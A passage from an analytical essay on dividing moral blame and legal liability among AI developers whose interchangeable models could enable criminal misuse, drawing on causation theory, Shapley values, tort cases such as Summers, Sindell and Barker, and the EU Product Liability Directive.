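which is positive whenever p is above 1/12, or about 8%. If withholding cost nothing, any chance at all would be enough, as Parfit argues for cases of this kind. If p were zero, withholding would cost 1 unit and prevent no harm, although society would be 7 units better off if all five withheld. The developers would then have a good reason to seek an agreement, even if none of them had a good reason to act alone.

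*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter that rejects Parfit's original appeal to groups, suggests that when an act makes no difference, its wrongness depends on the person's intentions. This test distinguishes a murderer from someone who fires a gun by accident. It is less helpful for judging AI developers, because most of them presumably do not want criminals to use their models. They are usually criticized for foreseeing misuse and doing too little about it.

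### Causes that nobody needed

The defence might also mean that the developer did not cause the harm at all. That would follow if something caused a harm only when the harm would not have happened without it. But then neither killer caused the victim's death, and none of five equivalent models caused any harm.

Legal theorists and philosophers often use a more permissive standard, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. An act passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that act. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No particular walker was needed, but each was necessary within a pair that could have lifted the trunk, so each helped to cause the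 rescue.

The test works the same way for two equivalent models. C's release, together with the attackers' plans and their victims' weak defences, was enough to make the harm possible. The plans and weak defences would not have been enough on their own. The same is true of C′, so both releases count as causes, and with five equivalent models all five would. Being replaceable therefore doesn't show that a developer contributed nothing.

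Braham and van Hees turn the test into a measure by counting how many sufficient sets depend on each act. An act's share is its count divided by the sum of everyone's counts. When either of two models would be enough, each is necessary in one sufficient set, so each has a share of 1/2. With five such models, each has a share of 1/5.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a different measure, which they call the degree of responsibility:

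1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is already decisive and each has a responsibility of 1. For two equivalent models k is 1, because removing one makes the other decisive. For five, k is 4.

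| Measure | Each of two equivalent models | Each of five equivalent models |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share of 12 units | 6 | 2.4 |
| NESS test | A cause | A cause |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/2 | 1/5 |

Both fractions match the Shapley shares here. They also match for pure substitutes of unequal strength if the analyst applies them to each layer of harm separately, which again assigns 2 units to A, 3.5 to B and 6.5 to C.

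The measures give different results when some models are enough for an attack only in combination. Suppose attackers have models X, Y and Z, where Z alone is enough for an attack but X and Y are enough only together.

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Shapley | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

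Preventing the attack would require removing Z and either X or Y. Each model is therefore one change away from being decisive, so Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns them equal responsibility. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for ignoring that one participant, here Z, belongs to both pairs that could have changed the outcome. It proposes a measure based on the Shapley value instead.

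Braham and van Hees prefer not to use the Shapley value for past events, mainly because of its additivity axiom. Combining two situations can create a new pattern of causes, so they see no reason why the causal shares in the combined situation should be the sum of the shares in the original two. This objection is less serious for a levy on expected harm, where the analyst adds up amounts of damage rather than explaining how one attack happened.

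### Models that attackers never used

All these figures treat the available models as if each had played an equal part. In a real attack, the attackers may have used C and not C′. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's responsibility is 0, while Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analysis may consider a world in which Billy throws accurately but somehow misses.

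By this reasoning, C's developer is at least half responsible for the attack and the developer of C′ isn't responsible. But if the outcome is that criminals had access to a 12-unit model all year, both developers are equally responsible. An analyst therefore has to specify the outcome before calculating anyone's responsibility.

The variety of measures has led some philosophers to doubt that causation comes in degrees. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) compare the roles of oxygen and lightning in a forest fire. Oxygen was more necessary, since a careless smoker might have started the fire without the lightning. Lightning came closer to being sufficient, because forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. Necessity and sufficiency also conflict as measures for equivalent models, because each model is sufficient for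 the harm but none is necessary.

Baron and colleagues argue that people can grade blame without grading causation. In one example, several people each pour ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake, but nearly all of one person's liquid evaporates first. That person caused less pollution, which is enough to explain a difference in blame. The approach suits additive models but doesn't divide the damage from substitutes. Still, it shows that choosing between 1/2 and 3/5 as a causal share need not settle how much blame anyone deserves.

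### From causal share to blame

People with equal causal shares can deserve very different amounts of blame. Braham and van Hees imagine a junior officer who orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have overruled the order, says nothing. Their measure gives each officer half of the causation, but they hold the senior officer more responsible because that officer had the authority to stop the execution.

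The most important differences between AI developers are what they could foresee, what precautions would have cost and what they were trying to do. Suppose C and C′ are equally capable, and each would add 12 units of harm a year without safeguards. C's developer spends 1 unit a year on safeguards that stop 90% of the harm. The developer of C′ could do the same but doesn't. Attackers use C′, so the total is still 12 units. C's developer is much less responsible because the developer of C′ could have prevented 10.8 of those units at a cost of 1.

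The Shapley shares, 0.6 for C and 11.4 for C′, support the same conclusion, but because of luck, the developer that contributed to a disaster may not be the one most to blame. Suppose a skilled attacker who has never heard of C′ gets past C's safeguards and causes a disaster. C's release helped cause it and the release of C′ did not, yet the developer of C′ took a much larger risk with other people's safety and was lucky that this attacker used another model.

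Philosophers have long disputed whether luck should affect blame. Parfit contrasts a "Causal View", on which blame depends partly on the harm someone did, with a "Kantian View", on which it depends only on what they intended and tried to do. He favours the Kantian View but admits that ordinary reactions follow the Causal View. A parent who leaves a baby in the bath feels far guiltier if the baby drowns than if it is unharmed. For developers, the Kantian View has the practical advantage that a regulator can judge their precautions before anyone gets hurt.

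Cost matters because developers are to blame only for failing to do what they could reasonably have done. If the safeguards for C′ cost 15 units a year instead of 1, leaving them out would be easier to defend, but the developer would still have to explain why the model's benefits justified releasing it without them. Intent also matters, so a company that removes safeguards to attract criminals deserves more blame than one that removes them to help medical researchers, even if attackers benefit equally.

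Chockler and Halpern build foresight into a formal definition of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given what the agent believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown rifle has a live bullet, the person holding that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if C's developer knows that C will enable an attack and sees a 50% chance that one equivalent model will be available, its degree of blame is

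0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

The calculation can also use what the agent should have believed. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects may bear no blame if the calculation uses the doctor's actual beliefs, but a great deal if it uses what a competent doctor would have known. By that second measure, a developer that skipped standard tests could not plead ignorance of what they would have shown.

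But as a guide to moral blame, this definition gives too much weight to rivals. A developer that was certain that four equivalent models existed would have a degree of blame of only 1/5, however cheap its safeguards were. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and most of the alternatives open to the agent, which moral judgements need to consider.

### When nobody has safeguards

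The hardest case is when C and C′ both lack safeguards and neither developer would prevent anything by adding them alone. One response is that each developer is failing to do its fair share. Glover accepts this kind of complaint against someone who stops helping to push a car, because the others have to push harder. He rejects it against someone who doesn't vote in an election that their party will win anyway, because nobody else has to do more.

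An unprotected model has a worse effect than either, because it makes a rival's precautions useless. C's developer therefore has a reason to offer to add safeguards if the rival does the same, and is harder to excuse if it refuses such an offer.

### Whether responsibility must add up to 100%

Braham and van Hees designed their causal shares to sum to 1, but they say that responsibility does not have to. A person can be one of several causes and still be fully responsible. Parfit likewise denies that there is a fixed quantity of blame to share out, so the two killers in his example do not each deserve half the blame a lone murderer would.

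If blame had to sum to 100%, five equally reckless developers would each bear 20%, and a hundred would each bear 1%. A developer that had already released a model recklessly could then reduce its blame by waiting for others to do the same, which seems clearly wrong.

Credit works in a similar way. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (benthams, 2026) describes two people who together save two lives, when neither would have saved anyone alone. It argues that each should count their own action as saving two lives, not one. Likewise, when an attack requires two complementary models, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each developer a responsibility of 1, for a total of 2, because each could have prevented the whole attack.

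The developers' blame can also sum to less than 100%. If they all took every reasonable precaution and an attacker still got through in a way nobody could have foreseen, the attacker is to blame and the developers may not be. But blaming the attacker fully does not reduce the blame a reckless developer deserves.

A regulator can therefore condemn or fine every reckless developer without deciding what fraction of the harm each one caused. Compensation, however, must be divided into shares that add up to the total damage. If five equally blameworthy developers each paid in full for the same 12 units of damage, they would pay 60 units in total.

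## Legal liability when several developers could have caused the harm

Courts can hold several defendants liable for the same loss without letting the victim collect it more than once. They first have to decide which defendants are liable, and they usually start with the "but for" test. Under this test, the victim must prove that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct.

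How the test works for AI misuse depends on what investigators can establish. They may know that the attackers used model C, although a rival model, C′, would have worked just as well. They may know that the attackers used AI but not which model. Or they may find that the attackers used several models together.

### When investigators know which model the attackers used

The running example shows how easily a claim can fail. The criminal group succeeds in 11% of its attacks with C and in 5% without AI. If every attack that works without AI would also work with C, then C made the difference in 6 out of every 11 successful attacks, or 55%, which is just enough for a victim to pass the test. But the group could have used B instead and succeeded in 9.5% of its attacks. C made the difference in only 1.5 out of 11 successful attacks compared with B, or 14%, and in none compared with C′.

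Evidence about a particular attack can outweigh these averages. Records might show that C found a flaw that nobody in the group could have found, but the developer could still reply that C′ would have found it too.

Courts don't normally excuse someone who caused harm just because someone else was ready to cause it. A reckless driver who hits a pedestrian is liable even if a second reckless driver was close behind. The NESS test described earlier gives the same result. If courts always excused C's developer because C′ was available, the victim would get nothing, since the developer of C′ would also escape liability because nobody used it.

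US law goes further when two causes are both at work. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, a jury may treat a negligent force as a substantial factor in the harm even when it and another force were each enough to cause it. The Supreme Court of California noted this rule in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). The case against C's developer is easier because C was the only model at work.

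The developer has a better argument if its only fault was leaving out a safeguard. In 1962 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected a claim over a missing safety belt because the worker who fell would not have worn one. C's developer could argue that if C had refused them, attackers would have switched to C′. But the safety belt would have been useless because of the worker's own choice. Here the safeguard would have been useless because of another company's dangerous product, and it would be strange if one company's carelessness excused another's.

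The "but for" test works well when attackers use several models as complements. If model X found a flaw, model Y wrote the code to exploit it, and the attack needed both, then both models pass the test. If Y only did routine work that the attackers could have done themselves, Y fails it.

### Paying the whole loss or a share of it

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any liable defendant, who may then seek contributions from the others. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The choice between these rules matters most when a defendant is bankrupt or cannot be found.

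Joint and several liability usually applies when the harm is indivisible. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords quoted a judge's example of four men who separately strike the same person. The victim suffers shock and loses a month's wages. Each attacker is liable for all the lost wages, but only for the physical injuries he inflicted. Similarly, if attackers use model X to steal a company's data and model Y to damage its machines, a court may be able to separate the two losses, but it can't divide the loss from a power station shutdown that required both models.

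### The two hunters

*Summers* is the classic case of an unknown cause. Two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a companion, and a pellet hit the companion in the eye. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from. Each hunter was 50% likely to have caused the injury, so the victim could not prove a case against either. The Supreme Court of California therefore required each hunter to prove that the pellet had not come from his gun. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury.

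The court observed that defendants ordinarily have better evidence than the victim about who caused the harm. Developers of closed models often do, because they can search their records for the attackers' accounts, but open-weight developers lack this advantage because they can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

The rule also has two conditions that AI cases may not meet. Both hunters were careless, so a victim couldn't use the rule against a developer that had taken reasonable precautions. Both hunters were also in court, and it would be hard to sue every possible developer if the attackers could have used any of dozens of open-weight models.

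### Liability by market share

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a case with far more possible culprits. Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to prevent miscarriages, but it could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made DES using an identical formula, and decades later most daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. Only five companies were involved in the appeal.

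The court let a victim sue if the defendants together had sold a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after the plaintiff was born. The court reasoned that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay even when it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury.

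The court refused to treat the companies as conspirators merely because they had relied on one another's tests and marketing methods. The same reasoning would probably protect AI developers that copy a rival's weak safeguards. A 1972 case that the court distinguished poses a greater risk to them. In that case, six makers of blasting caps had delegated some safety work to their trade association, and the trial court was willing to hold that the makers jointly controlled the risk. The leading AI developers are also few, and they work together on safety through the Frontier Model Forum. Extending the blasting-cap theory to them could discourage useful cooperation.

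The New York Court of Appeals adopted a different version in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). It based liability on the risk each company had created for the public, measured by national sales. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy therefore couldn't avoid liability by proving that a particular victim's mother had taken another brand. The court considered it a windfall if a company avoided liability because its pills had a memorable shape. In an AI case, a closed developer could avoid liability under California's rule by using its records to show that the attackers had chosen another model, but it couldn't do so under New York's.

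Suppose attacks cause $100 million in damage and nobody can tell which of three models, D, E or F, the attackers used in each one. D accounts for 50% of use, E for 30% and F for 20%. Their developers would pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. If the victims could sue only the developers of D and E, they would collect $80 million, because California and New York limit each company to its own share.

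### Market share and risk

Market share was a reasonable measure of risk for DES because every company's pills were chemically identical, but AI models differ in capability and safeguards. Suppose models D, E and F are equally capable, and people try to misuse each in proportion to its overall use. D and E let through 10% of these attempts, and F lets through 60%.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
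| Share of use | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Payment by market share | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| Misuse attempts that get past safeguards | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Payment by share of risk | $25m | $15m | $60m |

Dividing liability by market share makes the developers of D and E pay twice as much as they would if liability were proportional to the risk they created, while F's developer pays a third as much. It also gives F's developer less reason to improve its safeguards. If F's safeguards became as good as the others' and the blocked attackers gave up, total damage would fall from $100 million to $50 million. F's developer would save only $10 million under market share, but $50 million if it paid by risk. It would therefore pay for a $30 million improvement if liability were based on risk, but not if it were based on market share.

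A court could narrow the market to the kind of use that creates the danger. New York counted only DES sold for use in pregnancy, and a court in an AI case could count only models that help with hacking. It would still have to account for safeguards, and usage figures would miss open-weight models run on private computers. The New York Court of Appeals noted that even for DES, California courts needed years of litigation to settle on a national market.

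Wisconsin takes one of two other states' approaches that the New York court considered and rejected. A jury there assesses how much risk each company created for the particular victim, and market share is only one piece of evidence. This rule could produce the $25 million, $15 million and $60 million in the table. It fits AI best, though the New York court feared that it would cause delay and inconsistent results across hundreds of cases.

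Washington first presumes that all the defendants have equal market shares. A company can lower its payment by proving that its share was smaller, and those that can't make up the difference. The developers of D, E and F would each start with a presumed share of one third. If E's developer proved its 30% and F's developer had no records because F was open-weight, the developers of D and F would split the other 70% equally. F's developer would pay $35 million instead of $20 million, which gives developers a reason to keep records. But D's developer would also pay $35 million, less than the $50 million it would owe based on its actual share.

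### Asbestos and the share of risk

English courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the victims had inhaled asbestos dust at several workplaces. Medical science could not establish which exposure had caused the disease, so the Court of Appeal rejected their claims under the "but for" test. The House of Lords allowed claims against any employer that had wrongfully exposed the victims to significant amounts of dust.

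One of the judges, Lord Bingham, pointed out that otherwise an employer could get complete immunity from mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to too much asbestos. The same argument applies to AI. If the existence of rival models were a complete defence, a developer could avoid liability by waiting to release a dangerous model until an equally dangerous one was available.

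In *Barker*, the judges ruled by four to one that each employer owed damages only in proportion to its share of the total risk, according to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*. Lord Hoffmann compared an employer to someone buying raffle tickets, whose chance of winning grows with each ticket. He accepted that someone who has caused harm shouldn't pay less because others caused it too. But these employers were liable only because they might have caused the harm, so he thought it fair to divide the loss according to the probability that each had caused it.

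The proportionate rule was hard on some victims. In one of the three cases before the court, two bankrupt employers with bankrupt insurers accounted for 83.22% of a worker's period of exposure, so the solvent employers owed only 16.78% of the damages. Parliament reacted within months. The Compensation Act 2006 made each employer liable to mesothelioma victims in full, with a right to contributions from the others, as UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains.

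The Act can severely affect a defendant that added little to the risk. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the employer had increased a worker's exposure by only 18% over what she inhaled from the general atmosphere. The employer argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure. The court rejected the argument, so the employer was liable for the whole disease.

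The Act covers only mesothelioma, so an English court that extended the *Fairchild* exception to AI would probably divide the loss as in *Barker*. That proportionate rule still applies where the Act doesn't. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* reports that in a 2015 case from Guernsey, which has no equivalent Act, the Supreme Court held an insurer responsible for only 22.08% of the loss. Dividing the loss by risk would again give D, E and F shares of $25 million, $15 million and $60 million.

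It is far from certain that a court would extend the exception. In *Barker* the House of Lords required all the possible causes to work in the same way, so the exception would not help someone whose lung cancer might have come from either asbestos or smoking. Two models that write similar malicious code seem to meet this condition, but a model and a stolen password probably don't. A court might also refuse if better record-keeping could have identified the model, since it was the limits of medical science that kept the asbestos victims from proving the cause.

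Mr Barker had caused some of his own exposure while self-employed. The exception still applied, although the lower courts had reduced his damages by 20%. This part of the decision would help victims of AI misuse, since a careless developer couldn't escape liability merely because another party that might have caused the harm had done nothing wrong.

### Shapley values and tort law

Liable defendants still have to settle what each owes. Bruno Deffains explains in a 2022 preface to Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) that under French law, defendants at fault pay according to the seriousness of their faults and their contribution to the harm. If none was at fault, the court considers only their causal roles and can fall back on equal shares.

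Ferey and Dehez argue that a weighted Shapley value reproduces the American approach in the latest Restatement, which recommends dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. They mainly consider wrongs that occur in sequence, such as when a motorist injures a pedestrian and a doctor's mistake then makes the injury worse.

Suppose attackers use model X to break into a company and do $40 million of damage, then use model Y inside the network to do another $60 million. Y would have been useless without X. The court first assigns the $40 million to X's developer, because Y had no part in it. It then divides the $60 million that required both models. An equal split gives the ordinary Shapley values, $70 million for X and $30 million for Y. If Y's developer was twice as much at fault as X's, it pays $40 million of the $60 million, and X's developer pays the other $20 million,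 for a total of $60 million.

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of defendants can object to it. In this example, Y's developer could object to paying more than $60 million, because the absence of Y would have prevented only that much damage. They show that weighted Shapley values always produce acceptable judgments, and that the weights can be inferred from any acceptable judgment. A judge who orders payments of $60 million and $40 million is therefore implicitly treating Y's developer as twice as responsible for the joint damage.

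That guarantee doesn't extend to substitutes. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) places these liability games in a class where a player never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one, but a substitute adds less when the other is already present. If C and C′ would each enable $12 million of damage alone and the same $12 million together, removing only one prevents no damage. Each developer could therefore object to paying anything, so no judgment that compensates the victim is acceptable in this sense. The Shapley value still assigns each developer $6 million of the liability, but either could object that the other's model would have enabled the same damage anyway.

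Pharmacists often filled prescriptions for the drug DES with whatever brand they had in stock, so if one company had left the market, others would probably have replaced most of its pills. Its leave-one-out contribution was therefore close to zero, but courts in California and New York still made it pay according to its sales. These payments also differ from Shapley shares, which would be equal if every company could have supplied the whole market, however much each had sold.

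The difference is even clearer when investigators know that attackers used C. A court would normally assign the full $12 million to C's developer and nothing to the developer of C′. Shapley shares are therefore more useful in court when several models contributed to the same damage than when some were merely available.

### The attacker's crime

Rules for dividing damages help a victim only if the developers are legally at fault, which is harder to establish for misuse than for a harmful drug. In a misuse case, the attacker chose to commit a crime, and a court may decide that this choice breaks the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

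A developer's defence that it could not have foreseen a user's crime is weak when the missing precaution should have prevented that crime. If a developer's own tests show that its model can build working exploits, the developer can hardly call hacking unforeseeable. Using test results as evidence in this way could discourage companies from testing, unless courts also hold them responsible for what a careful developer would have discovered.

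The victim must also show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Courts are generally reluctant to make companies protect strangers from other people's crimes. They are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which make up much of the cost of cybercrime. A hospital patient who is injured during a ransomware attack has a better chance of recovering damages than a company that lost a week's sales.

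A developer is more likely to be liable if it knew about the attacker. Under the Restatement rule that the court in *Sindell* quoted, someone who knows that another person is acting wrongfully and gives them substantial help shares liability for the harm. The rule could apply to a developer that keeps serving an account after its monitoring has identified the user as a ransomware gang. It is much less likely to apply to a developer that failed to notice.

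Open-weight releases add another step between the developer and the harm, because someone may have removed the model's safeguards before the attacker used it. The developer could blame that person, but retraining a model to stop refusing is so common that a court might well find it foreseeable. Lack of evidence is a larger obstacle. If the attacker ran the model on a private computer that investigators never find, the victim may have no way to prove which model it was.

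Even a successful claim may leave the victim with little money if the jury also assigns fault to the attacker. Suppose a jury puts 80% of the responsibility for a $100 million loss on an attacker who is still at large. Under proportionate liability, the developers owe only $20 million between them. Under the rule the Restatement recommends, defendants who failed to protect someone from a specific deliberate wrong would also owe the wrongdoer's share. This rule seems right for a developer whose only relevant duty was to prevent misuse.

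The closest recent example of a court dividing fault between an AI developer and a user is a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Because the driver was careless rather than criminal, the percentages are weak evidence of how a jury would treat a hacker.

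In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims over her son's suicide against Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot he had used, and against Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had divided responsibility between the two companies. No court appears to have apportioned damages for criminal misuse among several AI developers.

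### Developers that cannot pay

Liability gives a developer little reason to be careful if it couldn't pay the damages. A company with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to spend $12 million on safeguards, even if they would certainly prevent a $100 million loss.

*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* used a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment to study two firms that jointly caused harm. Firms that might be unable to pay invested too little in reducing the harm. The better of the two liability-sharing rules depended on how much money each firm had, so the study suggests choosing the rule according to the firms' finances.

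Suppose F's developer goes bankrupt. If courts divide the $100 million by risk, the developers of D and E owe $25 million and $15 million, and victims lose the other $60 million. If courts impose joint and several liability, victims can collect the full amount from the developers of D and E, who would pay $62.5 million and $37.5 million if they split it in the same ratio. Two developers with good safeguards would then cover the share of one with bad safeguards. They could avoid paying in a negligence case by showing that they took reasonable care, but not under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

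Compulsory insurance would protect victims without shifting the whole cost to rivals. It would also give developers a reason to improve their safeguards if insurers charged more for riskier models.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

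When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. In the earlier example, a victim with a valid claim could recover the whole loss from the developer of either X or Y. A company that pays can seek contributions from the others under national law. Under the directive, a company generally cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage, which weakens one of the main defences to misuse claims.

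However, the directive has no market-share rule. If nobody can tell whether attackers used D, E or F, the victim's claim still depends on how national law treats uncertain causation. It is also unclear whether a model is defective merely because criminals can get help from it. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a developer might argue that its model only supplied information. That argument would be weaker for an AI agent that carried out the attack itself.

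Many victims of cyberattacks will fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, so a company can't use it to recover its losses from ransomware. Individuals can recover for death, injury and damage to property that they don't use solely for professional purposes. They can also recover for the destruction or corruption of data, but only if they don't use the data for professional purposes at all. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that releases an open-weight model as part of its business may still be covered, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market can be liable as its manufacturer.

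### Liability for catastrophes

Ordinary damages can't deter the worst outcomes, because no developer or insurer could pay for them and there might be no working court to order payment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't solve this, since they concern disclosure rather than compensation. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts impose strict liability for harm from especially dangerous AI systems and that developers be required to carry insurance. If a smaller accident showed that a system could have caused a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for that risk.

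Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of a related kind. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, a court would have to add

$10 million / 0.1 = $100 million

to the damages for the smaller accident.

US constitutional law is an obstacle to using punitive damages this way. The Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and has forbidden juries to use them to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. If the smaller accident did $5 million of damage, the extra $100 million would be twenty times the compensation. Legislation might help, but it couldn't override a constitutional limit.

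The proposal would require juries to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, and their errors could be enormous. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in ten million, the correct addition to the award would be $10 million instead of $100 million. Large awards could also discourage useful models, especially open-weight ones, whose developers can't control later use. The proposal is strongest for developers that know more about their models' dangers than regulators do, because it gives them a reason to act on that knowledge before an accident.

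Weil's approach also requires a rule for overlapping models. If five equivalent models create the same $10 million expected loss, and attackers need only one of them, each developer's Shapley share is $2 million. If each model has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, the extra damages would then be $20 million per accident instead of $100 million.
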